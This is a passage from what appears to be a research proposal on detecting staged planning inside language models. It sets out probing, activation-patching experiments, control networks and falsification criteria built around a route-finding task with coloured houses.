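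The task varies planning and execution separately, as the human studies of mathematical problem solving did. Changing the request to "Fetch Maya's item" makes planning harder by adding one lookup. Having the model walk six blocks instead of two makes execution longer. The longer route always takes more tokens, whatever happens inside the model, so the experiment should test whether the planning step stays the same when the route is longer.

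### What each explanation predicts

Researchers would train probes for the house and the direction at the colon and at the last "walk", where the model chooses which way to turn. They would build the cross-layer matrices, fit HMP to what each layer adds at the two positions, and then patch the colon. Four explanations give different results:

| Explanation | Matrix for the house | Effect of one more lookup | Patching the colon |
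|---|---|---|---|
| Staged plan | A block at the colon, starting where the house is written | The house appears later at the colon; the direction appears at the same layer as before | Changes the turn, but only within a certain range of layers |
| Passive storage | The same block | The house appears later at the colon and again at the last "walk", where the model repeats the work | No effect |
| Improvisation | Chance at the colon; a block at the last "walk" | The house appears later at the last "walk" only | No effect |
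| Smooth drift | Scores that change gradually between layers | A gradual shift, which a drift model predicts as well as a stage model | Any effect builds up and fades gradually |

The matrix at the colon can't distinguish a staged plan from passive storage, but the extra lookup can, because a model that uses the house it has stored doesn't need to find it again at the last "walk". Smooth drift is an alternative to stages but is compatible with a plan, since a model could form and use a goal gradually. To detect such drift despite jitter, researchers should follow the probabilities of the possible turns on single prompts.

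### Patching before and after the point of use

Suppose the model has 60 layers. On the first half of the prompts, the house becomes readable at the colon in layer 20. At the last "walk", the house becomes readable in layer 34 and the direction in layer 36. From these invented numbers, we would predict that the model copies information about the house from the colon to the last "walk" at about layer 34.

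The researcher now runs the clock prompt and replaces the hidden state at the colon with the one from the lamp prompt. The two prompts use different maps, so the turn shows what the model took from the copied state:

| What a later step takes from the copied state | Turn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | South, the clock prompt's own answer |
| The item (lamp) | West, because the lamp is now in the blue house |
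| The house (red) | North, because the red house is now in the north |
| The direction (east) | East |

Only "north" would be evidence of an intermediate goal. "West" would mean that the colon had only passed on a word from the request, and "east" would mean that the model had prepared its output early.

The layer of the patch matters as well, because a change to the colon at layer 45 comes too late for a step that reads it at layer 34. A staged plan therefore predicts:

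| Layer patched at the colon | Turn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | South | The colon has not yet received the house, and later layers work it out from the clock prompt |
| 26 | North | The colon holds the red house when the last "walk" reads it |
| 45 | South | The last "walk" has already read the green house |

The patch should work from about layer 20 to layer 33. With the harder request, the lower limit should move up, perhaps to layer 25, while the upper limit stays the same. Walking six blocks should change neither limit. This test is stricter than finding one layer where patching works, because the researcher has to predict beforehand both where the model forms the goal (the lower limit) and where it uses the goal (the upper limit).

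The layer where a probe scores best is a poor guide to these limits. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model chooses between short-term and long-term options. Probes were most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was informative throughout the first 16 layers of one model, and only interventions could identify the layer with the largest effect.

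The researcher can also make the swap at different points while the model writes. If the information about the house stays at the colon until the model needs it, replacing the colon's stored states just before the last "walk" should work as well as replacing them at the start. If only the early swap works, the model has probably copied the information to the first "walk" and read it from there afterward. A swap made after the model has written the turn can't change that word, so it only checks that the software works.

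Two more interventions test whether the model uses the goal it formed itself. In the first, the researcher prevents later positions from attending to the colon. If the model still turns the correct way, it has another way to get the answer, as Gemma3 27B had for its rhymes. The second intervention is for cases where the model turned the wrong way. If it did so because it had stored the wrong house, inserting the correct one should correct the turn.

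### Controls and replication

The methods should first prove themselves on small networks whose workings are known. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* did this for states in artificial sequences, and this task needs at least three such networks:

- **A planted plan.** *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to follow a chosen causal model. During training, it swaps chosen hidden values between two inputs and rewards the output that the causal model would give after the same swap. Here the causal model would go from item to house to direction, with the house at the colon in a middle layer.
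- **No plan.** Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe myopic training, which removes the learning signal that rewards earlier positions for helping later ones. The network would need enough layers to do every lookup at the last "walk", or it would fail the task.
- **Storage only.** An extra training objective makes the colon encode the house, while a mask prevents later positions from reading it.

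Myopic training can greatly increase a model's error. In one setting of an artificial task that rewards preparing values in advance, Wu and colleagues report an error of 0.003 for an ordinary transformer and 1.03 for a myopic one. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. On ordinary text, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2 and grew with scale. The people who analyse the three networks should not know which is which.

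The probes need control labels. One control assigns each item a fixed random house, to show how well a probe could score by recognizing an item such as "lamp". A high score might only mean that the activations at the colon also encode the item, so a second control should shuffle the real labels among prompts at the same layer and position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the second control because its patches worked more often at earlier positions, so a probe could have used position to predict whether a patch worked. The probes still scored higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

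Patching also needs controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an intervention to produce the intended later events and to have a different effect from no change, a random change and a change aimed at another target. In the route task, patching the clock prompt's own state back in should leave "south" unchanged, and patching in a state that carries the yellow house should give "east", not "north". Researchers should also repeat the successful patches while holding later neurons within their normal ranges, as Liu and Chen did.

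The final test should use new wording and new goals. If the researchers chose the layers and positions using coloured houses and "Fetch the lamp", they should test them with a mill and an inn and with "Bring me the lamp". Prompts from one template are not independent, so the analysis should count templates and models rather than single prompts. If the harder request raises the lower limit in all six separately trained models, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 64. The models should come from several families, because the handoff of the rhyme to the newline appeared in only a few.

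### Results that would count against the method

Finding that a model improvises would not count against the method, provided the matrices and the inferred stages had pointed to improvisation before anyone patched the model. Four other results would:

1. The analysis finds a staged plan in the network without one or in the storage-only network, or misses the planted plan.
2. The matrices and stages predict a range of layers where patching should work, and the patches fail there even after the researchers have blocked other routes to the answer.
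3. The patches work, but the turn is usually "west" or "east", so what looked like a goal was the item or a finished output.
4. The inferred stages predict the limits on new prompts no better than a single pair of layers taken from earlier patching.

The fourth result would be the most damaging to the proposal from neuroscience. The model might still carry out a staged plan, but researchers could have found it by patching every layer and position, without a generalization matrix or a stage model.
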